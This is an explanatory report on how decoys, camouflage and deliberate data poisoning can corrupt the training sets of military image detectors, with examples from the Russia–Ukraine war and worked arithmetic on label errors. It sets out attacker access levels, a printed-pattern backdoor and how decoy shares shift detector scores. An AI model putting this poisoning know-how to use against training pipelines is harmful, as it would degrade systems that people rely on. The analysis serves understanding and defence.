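# Adversary deception and data poisoning aimed at military training datasets

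## How image detectors are trained, and where an opponent can interfere

An image detector is a computer program that draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and attaches a class name, such as "tank" or "truck". Armies run detectors on drone and satellite pictures because they collect far more imagery than people can look through, and some drones now use detectors to stay on a target in the last part of a flight. Engineers train a detector on examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. The training set is a large collection of images in which people have boxed and named the objects, and training adjusts the program until its own boxes and names resemble theirs.

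The most useful training images for a military detector show the enemy's equipment, so the enemy influences the training set when it chooses where to park its vehicles, how to paint them, and whether to put out decoys, which are fake objects such as inflatable tanks built to pass for real ones. Armies used these methods to mislead human observers long before detectors existed. When the images also train a detector, a misleading scene can do harm both when someone acts on it and when the detector learns from it. Researchers use the term data poisoning for cases where an opponent deliberately changes training data so that the resulting detector behaves wrongly. Decoys are documented in current wars, but public knowledge of poisoning comes mostly from experiments, few of which use military images.

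### How a detector learns

A detector finds objects and classifies them. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect*, a poisoning study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that this gives an attacker several possible goals. The attacker might want the detector to call a tank a truck, put the box in the wrong place, mark many tanks that are not there, or draw no box at all.

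Inside the program sits a large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how pixels turn into boxes and names. In training, the computer runs an image through the detector, compares the result with the label (the box and class name that a person attached), and works out a single number, the loss, which grows with the disagreement. In simplified form:

loss = box error + class error

Many designs calculate the box error as 1 minus the overlap, where the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator draws a box 100 pixels square around a tank, and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right. The boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the overlap is one third and the error is 0.67. A common class error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector assigns to the class named in the label. If the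 label is "tank", the penalty is 0.11 when the detector assigns that class a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it assigns 10%. Real detectors add other terms, such as a penalty for boxes drawn where the annotator drew none.

The computer then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

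It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times.

The loss measures the detector's distance from the label, whether or not the label is correct. If an annotator boxed an inflatable tank and labelled it "tank", a detector that rightly gives "tank" a probability of only 10% receives the penalty of 2.30, and the next adjustment pushes it towards the wrong answer. An opponent can therefore corrupt training just by changing the picture or the label, because ordinary training carries the change into the weights.

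Engineers test a trained detector on labelled images that they held back from training. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and the F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A detector with 90% precision and 70% recall has an F1 score of about 79%. This test is vulnerable because the held-back images usually come from the same archive as the training images, and often from the same annotators. If both sets contain inflatable tanks labelled "tank", the detector can score very well even though it has learned to identify decoys as tanks.

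### The path of one frame

In Ukraine, the path to a working detector starts with a drone recording a scene, such as a Russian tank at the edge of a wood. The recording depends on the drone's sensor, because an object's signature (how it appears to a sensor, by shape, colour, heat or radar return) differs between sensors. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, a UK government press release of August 2026, describes thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield that supply Ukraine's training data.

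The footage then goes into an archive, which was often first built for another purpose. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters (RNZ, 2024). According to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*, his group built OCHI to show the military the feeds of nearby crews on one screen, and only later realised the video could train AI. In December 2024 the archive was growing by an average of more than six terabytes a day.

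A person or program has to choose which frames to use for training. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames. Ukraine's main labelled collection has five million, equivalent to only 46 hours of continuous video. The two systems are separate, so these figures don't give a sampling rate, but they suggest how little drone footage reaches a training set. Successive frames are also nearly identical, which is a good reason to keep only a few from each flight. An opponent can put a tank in front of a camera but can't control whether that frame is selected.

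Annotators then draw a box around each object they see and label it. They work from a small overhead image, which sometimes shows only a patch of heat, and they cannot inspect the object in person. Labelling is also expensive. In 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave the company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The work underpins the agency's part of Maven, the American military's programme for automated image analysis.

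After training and testing, detectors are used in the field. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes two common cases. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course in the final stage. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". A detector also runs inside DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, where it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. According to the ministry, which owns the detector, it detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This figure measures recall and leaves out false alarms, which are needed to calculate an F1 score.

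The ministry continuously adds new frames for retraining, so what the drones film this month may shape a later detector. In many labelling projects, the current detector also draws the initial boxes and people only correct them, so any mistake they overlook becomes a label in the retraining data.

### Avengers Labs and Enabled Intelligence

Avengers Labs, also called Avengers AI Labs, is the Ukrainian platform on which companies train models with these frames. The team behind DELTA built it, and most of its data comes from DELTA. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the collection contains 5 million annotated frames, showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as the Shahed attack drone. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The British government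 refers to "millions of objects" but gives no number of frames, so Ukraine is the only source for the 5 million figure.

Kyiv opened the data to others in steps. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister announced that allies could train drone software on it, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) describes two later agreements. The first, with Germany in April, covered data from DELTA and other systems. The second, signed on 24 August, made Britain the first foreign partner to enter Avengers Labs itself, although others had already received Ukrainian training data. Denmark has since joined, and Ukraine is merging Avengers Labs with Brave1 Dataroom, a platform for training interceptor drones against Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI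 platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat*.

According to the ministry's statement, reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukraine anonymises the platform's data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting, and British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the collection. Ukrainian applicants must show that their owners and managers have no ties to Russia. These precautions guard against leaks and spies but do much less to keep deceptive images out of the data, because a frame of an inflatable tank is just as misleading after it has been anonymised and delayed.

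More than thirty Ukrainian companies already train models on Avengers Labs, and three products made with the platform are in use on the battlefield, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). A fault in the shared frames could affect products from several firms, though the extent would depend on how much each firm adds from its own sources.

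Peter Kant, chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop in June 2026 that the company was offering more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine, already labelled and validated, to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The size and quality are both his claims. The total can't be compared directly with Ukraine's, which counts annotated frames rather than hours of video. The selling point is that customers can skip much of the labelling and checking. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from. That may be ordinary commercial discretion, and approved buyers may learn more, but the source is part of the footage's provenance, the record of where an image or label came from and who has changed it.

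### Evasion, contamination and poisoning

In the earlier example of the tank at the edge of the wood, the army that flies the drones trains the detector, and the army with the tank is the opponent.

In evasion, an opponent changes the images a trained detector receives in use, but not the detector's weights. For example, a crew might hang netting over an armored vehicle's hull and break up the turret's outline with branches, so that a drone's detector, trained months earlier, draws no box around the vehicle.

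The drone still stored the frames. Some weeks later, an annotator reviews them, also misses the tank and leaves it without a box. In the next round of training, that patch of netting counts as background, so training penalizes the detector for correctly drawing a box there. The crew hid the tank only to survive, so this is contamination, which is misleading training data that gets in without anyone targeting the training set.

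Suppose the tank's side works out or guesses that such frames train the enemy's next detector. It could park netted tanks under the drones' flight paths day after day, hoping that annotators will keep missing them and the next detector will learn to ignore the netting. Or it could get someone with access to the archive to delete the boxes around tanks that annotators did spot. Both are data poisoning because they target the training set.

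Contamination and poisoning differ in purpose, which a single frame does not reveal. A picture of a netted tank could be either, so a decoy in a training set is not evidence of a poisoning campaign. The difference still matters to the defender, because an opponent who is poisoning the data can watch for results and change methods, while a crew that is only hiding has no interest in whether the detector improves.

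Liezenga and colleagues also list membership inference (finding out whether a given image was in the training set) and model stealing as attacks on AI systems. Both extract information without changing the detector's behaviour.

### Four levels of access

How much an opponent can do depends on which part of the frame's path it can reach.

| Access to | What the opponent can change | What stays out of reach |
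|---|---|---|
| The scene only | Vehicles, paint, netting, decoys, heat and radar return in front of the camera | Stored pixels, labels, the choice of frames |
| Images | Pixels in stored pictures; which pictures the archive holds | Boxes and class names |
| Labels | Class names, position of boxes, missing or extra boxes | The pictures themselves |
| Outside datasets or models | Images and labels in a borrowed collection, or the weights of a borrowed model | The army's own footage and labels |

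Every army in the field has the first level and doesn't need to hack anything to use it, but it lacks volume. For an opponent's scenes to make up 1% of a collection of 5 million frames, the other side's drones would have to film 50,000 frames of them, someone would have to select those frames, and annotators would have to label them as the opponent hoped.

To change stored images, an attacker needs to break into the system or have an insider's help. Liezenga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker could add imperceptible noise to military data, because strict security protects both the data and the cameras. Their experiments did not test this judgement about military practice. Because of that security, they studied a visible printed pattern, which soldiers could attach to a real tank to trigger a backdoor, a fault the detector has learned from poisoned training images. Such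 an attack requires access to the training data first and to the scene later.

An opponent with access to the labels can teach a detector that tanks are trucks without changing any picture. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the opponent changes the images and leaves the labels correct. The vetting at Avengers Labs does not establish who could poison the data, since the companies there train models without direct access to the frames. The risk lies with the people who draw the bounding boxes and whoever runs the software they use.

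The fourth level is the easiest to overlook, because the interference can happen years earlier and in a collection that has nothing to do with war. Engineers often start with a model that somebody else has pretrained on other pictures, then adjust it with their own. An army could therefore guard its own archive perfectly and still start from weights prepared by a stranger. Liezenga and colleagues report that this practice is spreading from civilian to military work, because building such systems without open datasets or pretrained models takes extremely long and is sometimes impossible. They also assume that nobody inspects all of a large open dataset by hand.

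## Decoys and altered vehicles used in current wars

Russia and Ukraine both deploy fake equipment and disguise their real equipment, and factories in Ukraine and China now make replicas in quantity. Most known decoys appear intended to fool a person watching a drone's video feed, and some add heat or a radar return to fool other sensors. A few disguises that have appeared since 2023 may be intended to fool machine vision, but that explanation usually comes from an outside expert, a journalist or a Telegram channel. The armies using these disguises have rarely explained them.

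### Replicas for human observers

Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, is the best-documented maker of decoys in the war with Russia. In February 2022, as Russian troops closed in on one of its plants, the unarmed staff built fake weapons from boxes, plastic and rubbish, and the head of the plant believes the fakes scared the Russians off. By September 2023 the company had supplied Ukrainian troops with more than 250 replicas and could make 10 to 15 a month, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2023). Building a replica took four days for the Soviet D-20 howitzer, fourteen for the American M777 howitzer and up to a month for one type of radar. The workers had never seen the originals in person and found the specifications on Google.

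Each replica cost between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. *True to life but without the price tag*, a 2023 CNN report by Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, put the fake M777 at under $1,000, compared with several million for the real gun. The head of the plant told the Financial Times that Russia had fired Kh-35 missiles worth about €1 million at a fake radar that cost $1,000. That would be a cost ratio of roughly a thousand to one in Ukraine's favour, but this is a single account from the decoy's manufacturer.

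Metinvest judges a decoy design by how quickly the Russians destroy it. The army brings back the wreckage, and when a decoy stands untouched for too long, the designers change it. Over many months, this process favors the designs that Russian observers find convincing.

Reports disagree on how many of Metinvest's decoys the Russians have destroyed. The company's spokesman told CNN "many hundreds", which seems inconsistent with the 250 or so that Metinvest said it had delivered by then. The Wall Street Journal's figure, relayed by The Jerusalem Post, was roughly half of the decoys, or about 125. The Jerusalem Post also treats it as a sign of success that Russia has reported destroying more Ukrainian weapons than Ukraine had. Decoys could explain that surplus, but so could exaggeration or two units claiming the same gun.

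A decoy can be wrecked without anyone having mistaken it for the real thing. In September 1944 the British set up 148 inflatable tanks close to the front line and lost about half of them to stray German shell fragments and Allied bombs that fell short. A hit from an expensive guided missile is better evidence of deception, because somebody had to choose the target. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian dummy tanks led NATO to believe that it had destroyed far more armour than it had.

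Fake aircraft are better documented because the attacking drone often films its target. In late 2023, a Russian Lancet, a small drone that dives onto its target and explodes, hit what looked like a Ukrainian Su-25 attack aircraft. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* identifies lightweight landing gear, weapon pylons of unequal length, missing air brakes and odd shadows, some of them visible in the Lancet's video. Unlike the drone's operator, analysts could pause the footage. Russia nevertheless claimed to have hit a real aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Inflatable Ukrainian F-16 Decoy Emerges At Defense Show*.

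On 26 January 2026, Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, flew a BM-35 attack drone to Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 km behind the front, and hit a full-scale mock-up of an F-16. Accounts differ on what Russia said it had hit. UNITED24 Media (2026) reported that Moscow had claimed a real fighter, but Rubicon's own post with the video, which SOFX (2026) quotes, called the target a mock-up for training technical crews. Euromaidan Press' *A Rubicon drone flew 200km for this* (2026) also notes that the unit conceded the target was a mock-up, and that the wings drooped and the air intake had the wrong shape.

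So the unit knew what it had hit by the time it published the video, though the operator may not have known during the attack. If Rubicon described the object correctly, it may have been a teaching aid that happened to stand on an airfield. Ukraine also has real F-16 airframes that can no longer fly. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) reports that the United States supplied many of them for training and suggests that they could also serve as decoys. A photograph of one would show a real F-16 that poses no threat.

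The two armies often contradict each other about whether a strike hit a real target. In July 2024 Moscow released a video of an Iskander-M ballistic missile hitting what it called two launchers and a radar of the American Patriot air defence system. Ukraine's air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, replied that the missile had hit decoys, Kyiv Post reported. Both sides had an obvious motive for their claims. Ukraine's claims about its own strikes can also be uncertain. In December 2025 its military intelligence service announced that it had destroyed a MiG-29 fighter in occupied Crimea, but The War Zone's *First Russian MiG-29 Claimed Destroyed In Ukraine* (2025) suggested that the aircraft might be out of service or even an elaborate fake.

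None of these reports mentions anyone making or placing a replica to fool AI. Metinvest's staff speak of Russian soldiers, drones and thermal sights. But a replica that fools a person may well fool an AI detector too.

### Heat and radar signatures

A thermal camera can expose a plywood howitzer that looks real in daylight, because wood doesn't hold heat the way a steel barrel does after dozens of rounds. Metinvest therefore put more metal into its model guns. Its later models give off heat, so they also look convincing at night, according to Odessa Journal. UNITED24 Media reports that makers of inflatable vehicles build in heat sources for the same reason.

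Radar measures the waves an object reflects, and an inflatable decoy's fabric reflects far less than armour does, so the maker has to add something metallic. Real air defence radars also transmit signals that an enemy can detect, so a decoy meant to fool an enemy searching for those signals needs a transmitter as well as the right shape.

Russia appears to be buying some of its decoys from China. In November 2026, The Daily Telegraph reported that Chinese companies were offering inflatable copies of Russian aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and air defence equipment. One of them, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the heat and radio emissions of working equipment, and shelters that appear to have military hardware inside, according to TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*. Some aircraft replicas reportedly cost only several hundred dollars.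 Some Chinese-made replicas had already been documented in Russian service.

The claims about heat and radio come from the seller. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia* reports that Gauss also says its products have passed tests in combat and can deceive radar, but the coverage contains no independent test of either claim. In one of the company's advertisements, a woman called Shina says a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks in March and then asked for heating pads and metallic paint. An advertisement is weak evidence of an actual order, though an inflatable would need heating pads to pass as a real tank on a thermal camera and metallic paint to pass as one on radar.

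Russia's spending on inflatable decoys is not known. The Telegraph found imports from China worth at least $121.8 million since the invasion under the customs code that covers them, but the same code covers camping equipment, sporting goods and other civilian products. At $500 apiece, that sum would buy about 244,000 inflatable aircraft, so most of the money presumably went on something else. Interia's summary nevertheless presents the figure as decoy spending. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* gives a more specific figure from Russian media, which reported purchases of at least 48 million roubles (almost $600,000) in 2021. The defence ministry was then ordering from a Russian manufacturer, Rusbal.

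Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the Telegraph that a successful decoy makes the enemy waste scarce precision weapons. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, attributed the growing importance of decoys to drones, which have made large equipment very hard to hide. Neither mentioned AI in the remarks the press quoted, and their explanations apply equally when a person looks at every image.

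Giving a decoy heat and metal may not be enough once software sorts the imagery. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that nobody could just put up an inflatable F-35 and expect people to believe it, because advanced algorithms would soon discount it. He argued that a decoy must copy both the aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. Allvin was describing what American decoys would need in a future war, not reporting how replicas have performed in Ukraine.

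### Disguises linked to machine vision

Car tyres laid on bombers were the first Russian disguise that Western officials connected with AI. In 2023 satellite pictures showed tyres spread over the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked several times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missiles that recognise a target by its picture than to serve as a crude shield against small drones, as some observers thought. A seeker in the nose of such a missile takes infrared images near the end of the flight and compares them with stored data on the target. Ukraine had recently received Western missiles of this kind, Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG, and was adapting its own Neptune missile to hit targets on land.

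A seeker that matches stored pictures doesn't have to contain a trained detector, so even if the War Zone is right about the missiles, the tyres may have had little to do with AI in the sense used here. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American headquarters for operations in the Middle East, made the link to AI in 2024. She gave the tyres as an unclassified example of a wider problem, saying that when they are put on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's headline presents this as American confirmation of Russia's motive, but in the quoted remark Moore described how tyres affect models and did not say why Russia used them.

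Her colleague Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, was more careful. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, he described defeating AI as the "presumed" purpose of the tyres. Neither official gave a test result, an error rate or the name of a model, and these accounts don't include how many missiles, if any, missed a bomber because of the tyres.

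Moore worried about speed, because a ground crew can cover a wing in tyres much faster than engineers can adapt a model. If the engineers need six months, the crew can switch to another covering the day after the new model is ready. Central Command was looking for tools that would let analysts with little technical training build a new model in seven days or less.

Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the concrete at Engels-2, next to real ones, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base, with a fake tower on top. The War Zone says the outlines are most likely meant to draw imaging seekers away from the real targets, and the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL describes them as lures for missiles. Both are journalists' interpretations, and neither outlet reports that an outline has diverted a missile. A flat outline has no height and casts no shadow, so it would presumably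 work better on a camera looking straight down than on one approaching at an angle.

#### Striped trucks

In early June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks with black-and-white stripes, some of which ran over the tyres. British ships carried similar "dazzle" patterns in the First World War to make submarine crews misjudge their course and speed. The Russian trucks faced drones instead. Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply roads far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs between $4,600 and $6,000. The Hornet's makers trained its targeting software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of the Telegraph's reporting. Tochnyi, a group that studies public footage, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

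The claim that the stripes target AI comes from outside specialists. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, reasoned from how detectors learn. He told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector if its training images contained nothing like them. Forest-green paint and the letter "Z" that marks many Russian vehicles are obvious clues for a detector, and the stripes remove the green. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint might work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer resemble the vehicles in the software's training images. He expected any one pattern to stop working soon, since engineers could retrain the software on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. RFE/RL had already found a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes.

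Neither man had tested the paint against a Hornet's software. The closest thing to an official response came from a spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. He said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was adapting too, but he wouldn't discuss specifics. His statement is some evidence that Ukraine pays attention to the disguises, but it doesn't show that the stripes worked or explain why Russia used them.

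Ukrainian and Bulgarian commentators doubted that the stripes are very effective. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which Vesti.bg quotes, thought they would hardly affect a human operator, who might not notice them through a thermal camera. Paint doesn't hide an engine's heat. Darik News' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове* (2026) adds that the high contrast may make a truck easier for a person to spot.

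The effect of the stripes depends partly on whether the operator or the software finds the truck first. Brave1's spokesman said that a human authorises every strike, and the Hornet's operator reportedly picks a target that the software may have flagged. If the operator relies on those flags while watching several drones at once, a striped truck that the detector misses might pass unnoticed. If the operator spots the truck by eye, the disguise has failed even if the detector misses it. The reports don't give the share of targets found in each way, or the hit rates for striped and plain trucks. Tochnyi's 130 strikes don't show whether the stripes work either, because they date from the month before the photographs appeared.

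#### Mannequin gun crews

The mannequins that appeared in November 2026 are meant to give drones a false target, rather than hide a real one as stripes are. According to Berliner Zeitung (2026), the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video of fake firing positions beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Photographs showed pickup trucks carrying dummies in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns. The decoys imitate the mobile gun crews that Russia uses to shoot down drones. The channel also reported small shelters and dugouts with more dummies inside.

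Exilenova+ suspected that the dummies were meant to fool drones that recognise targets by themselves. Other outlets repeated the idea, which makes it look better supported than it is. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* (2026) notes that the original material gives no purpose and that the explanation is the analysts' supposition. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) calls the explanation likely because Ukraine uses Hornet-2 drones with machine vision, but says there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works. The Polish site Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* suggests that the dummies could also waste Ukrainian commanders' time by making a stretch of road look better defended than it is.

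In 2024 the Telegraph described a row of uniformed Russian dummies in a wood at the front, one apparently holding a rocket launcher, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*. The newspaper thought they were meant to attract small drones that a pilot steers by video. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said the dummies could make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right target, since Russian soldiers often play dead when a drone is overhead.

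In June 2025 Exilenova+ itself gave the same sort of explanation, saying that Russian troops were using dummies to distract Ukrainian drone operators and make them waste ammunition, according to Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*. Seventeen months later it cited AI to explain a more elaborate version of the trick. The drones had changed in the meantime, so both explanations could be right. The dummies themselves don't show whether they were meant to fool a human pilot or a detector, because both would look for a figure in uniform beside a gun.

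### Cages and sheds over tanks

Some of the most drastic changes to a vehicle's appearance come from the protection that crews on both sides fit against drones that explode on contact. Vesti.bg describes "turtle tanks" under shed-like shells of corrugated metal, and others with flexible metal rods that stick out like branches to keep the blast away from the hull. Metinvest makes "Lancet catchers", mobile shelters about ten metres long that go over real armoured vehicles. The sources describe all of these as physical protection, and none says that the crews are trying to fool AI.

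A turtle tank is a tank covered by a shed-like shell of sheet metal. From above, the shell may look like a rough rectangle that hides the turret and hull, so a detector trained on bare tanks may not recognize it. An annotator labeling the frame later sees the same rectangle and may also fail to identify the tank. No published figures measure how often detectors miss turtle tanks in the field.

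## What decoys and disguised vehicles do to a detector that trains on them

Whether a misleading frame harms the next detector trained on it depends mostly on the frame's label. Suppose a drone films an inflatable tank and the annotator labels it "tank". If the inflatable looks exactly like a real tank, the detector will still find real tanks as well as before, because it has in effect trained on more pictures of tanks, but it will also raise false alarms on inflatables. A crude decoy with the same label can do wider damage, because the detector learns to count a rough green block with a pole on the front as a tank and may start marking sheds and farm trailers.

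An annotator who knows that a tank in an image is fake may label it "decoy" or leave it without a box. Training then lowers the probability that the detector assigns to "tank" for everything that looks the same. This improves the detector if the image shows some difference between the decoy and a real tank. Otherwise, the detector also assigns a lower probability to real tanks.

Training on disguised vehicles rarely harms a detector if they are labeled correctly. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, another TNO study, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) mixed pictures of camouflaged vehicles into a detector's training set, and the detector's results on bare vehicles barely changed. A disguise therefore helps its owner mainly while the training set lacks examples of it or annotators mislabel them.

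### How the share of decoys sets the score

Some arithmetic shows how far correct labels can mislead. Take one appearance, such as a tank seen from above at the edge of a field, and suppose the training set contains N_t images of real tanks and N_d images of decoys that all look like this. Annotators label every real tank correctly but mistake a share *m* of the decoys for tanks. A well-fitted detector's score for this appearance then tends to:

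tank score = (N_t + m·N_d) ÷ (N_t + N_d)

This follows from the class error. The detector can't tell these images apart, so it has to give all of them the same score, *p*. Each image labelled "tank" adds −ln *p* to the error, and each of the others adds −ln(1 − *p*). If K of the N images carry the label "tank", then:

total error = −K ln *p* − (N − K) ln(1 − *p*)

slope = −K/*p* + (N − K)/(1 − *p*)

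Training stops changing the score when the slope reaches zero, at *p* = K/N, where K = N_t + m·N_d and N = N_t + N_d.

In this example, the training set contains 100 images of real tanks and 900 of decoys. The detector reports a box only when its score passes a threshold that engineers choose, here 0.5.

| Share of decoys labelled "tank" (*m*) | Images labelled "tank" | Tank score | What the detector marks |
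|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | All tanks and all decoys |
| 0.5 | 550 | 0.55 | All tanks and all decoys |
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | Nothing |

In the bottom row, every label is correct and the detector misses all 100 real tanks. It starts missing them when annotators mistake fewer than about 44% of the decoys for tanks, so more careful labelling could turn a detector with many false alarms into one that misses the enemy's tanks.

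A score of 0.1 is accurate as long as nine in ten such objects are decoys. It becomes too low if the opponent packs away the inflatables and sends real tanks across the same fields, because each tank still scores 0.1. With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the detector would catch the tanks, but with the original mix it would also flag every decoy, giving 100% recall, 10% precision and an F1 score of about 18%.

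The result rests on several assumptions. The images must contain no usable difference between tanks and decoys, even in the background. The detector must have learned the general appearance and not memorised individual images. It must also use the ordinary class error, because the extra weight that some designs give to rare classes or difficult examples moves the limit. N_t and N_d count training images, not vehicles. An inflatable that stands in one field for a month may appear in far more images than a tank that drives past once, so a few dozen decoys might be enough to produce 900 images.

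The assumption of perfect labels is also hard to satisfy. If decoys and real tanks look the same in an image, an annotator can't tell them apart either and would probably label them all "tank". Getting *m* close to zero takes outside knowledge, such as a later video of the object deflating or a reading from a second sensor. The armies most exposed to this trap are those that investigate decoys carefully and then train on ordinary camera images that don't show what the investigators learned.

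An experiment on missing labels gives the arithmetic some indirect support. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) deleted 30% of the labels in each class of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and trained a Faster R-CNN detector on the rest. By that arithmetic, an object that is labeled only 70% of the time should end up with a score near 0.7. The published results don't test that number, but they show the expected pattern. The detector still ranked objects above background, but its absolute scores shifted, and it fell further behind a detector trained on all the labels as the threshold rose. Engineers could recover most of the performance by choosing a lower threshold for each class. No threshold can separate perfect decoys from tanks, however, because both get the same score.

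### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually study wrong labels by randomly corrupting a chosen share of the labels in a good civilian dataset, then training a detector on it. They measure the damage in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds and averages the result over the classes.

*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to military imagery. Its dataset holds 28,036 aerial images, in which the average object is less than 13 pixels across. Deleting labels or adding false ones lowered mAP by less than 2 points, even at a rate of 60%. Wrong class names did more harm, and Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 17.0 to 14.1 when 40% of objects had the wrong class. Badly drawn boxes did the most damage. Shifting and resizing them by up to 30% of the object's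 size nearly halved the mAP of another detector, FCOS.

Wrong class labels hurt rare classes most. At the 40% rate, FCOS's score for vehicles, a common class, fell from 24.5 to 24.2, while its score for swimming pools fell from 4.7 to zero. An air defence launcher that is rare in the training data would be similarly vulnerable, because there would be few correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones.

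Label errors ranked similarly in street scenes filmed from a car. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019), a detector scored 0.629 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with clean labels, 0.518 with half of the boxes missing, and 0.385 with the class names swapped throughout half of the images. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) reports the same order for COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with wrong classes hurting most, then boxes around nothing, then missing boxes.

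Label errors do more damage when the training set is small. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) used labels for only 10% of the same street-scene collection and randomly reassigned the class of 20% of the objects. That cut mAP from 47.2 to 35.9, a loss of almost a quarter, although about 87% of the labels were still correct.

These experiments are a poor guide to decoys because random errors are spread over the whole dataset. If a tenth of all tanks are mislabeled at random, the other nine tenths are still labeled correctly, so the detector learns "tank" for every appearance. Errors from decoys are concentrated in one appearance. In Ukraine's collection of 5 million frames, 900 frames of decoys would make up less than 0.02%, far below any error rate in these studies. But they would outnumber the 100 frames of matching real tanks nine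 to one, and the rest of the collection would not affect what the detector learns about that appearance. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that decoys have not harmed the detector.

Wrong labels also distort test results. *Impact of Data Quality on Deep Neural Network Training* (2020) mislabelled 10% of the objects in both the training and the test images and measured an mAP of 44.2. With correct test labels, the detector scored 80.9. Random errors in the test labels made a decent detector score poorly, whereas decoys labelled "tank" in both sets, as noted earlier, make a detector look better than it is.

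### When the picture shows a difference

Most real decoys have some flaw, such as a sagging barrel, a visible rope or no track marks in the mud behind them. Suppose the flaw shows in a share *v* of the decoy images and never on a real tank, and that every label is correct. The detector can then give flawed objects a score near zero. For objects without a visible flaw, the limit becomes:

tank score = N_t ÷ (N_t + (1 − *v*)·N_d)

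With the same 100 tanks and 900 decoys, a real tank scores 0.18 if half of the decoy images show the flaw, 0.53 if 90% do, and 1.0 if all do. The flaw therefore has to show in about eight out of nine decoy images for real tanks to pass a threshold of 0.5. If annotators had labelled every decoy "tank", the flaw would not help the detector predict the labels.

Most of a decoy's flaws are hard to see from a distance. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a seven-metre hull is about 14 pixels long, and a sagging barrel may not show.

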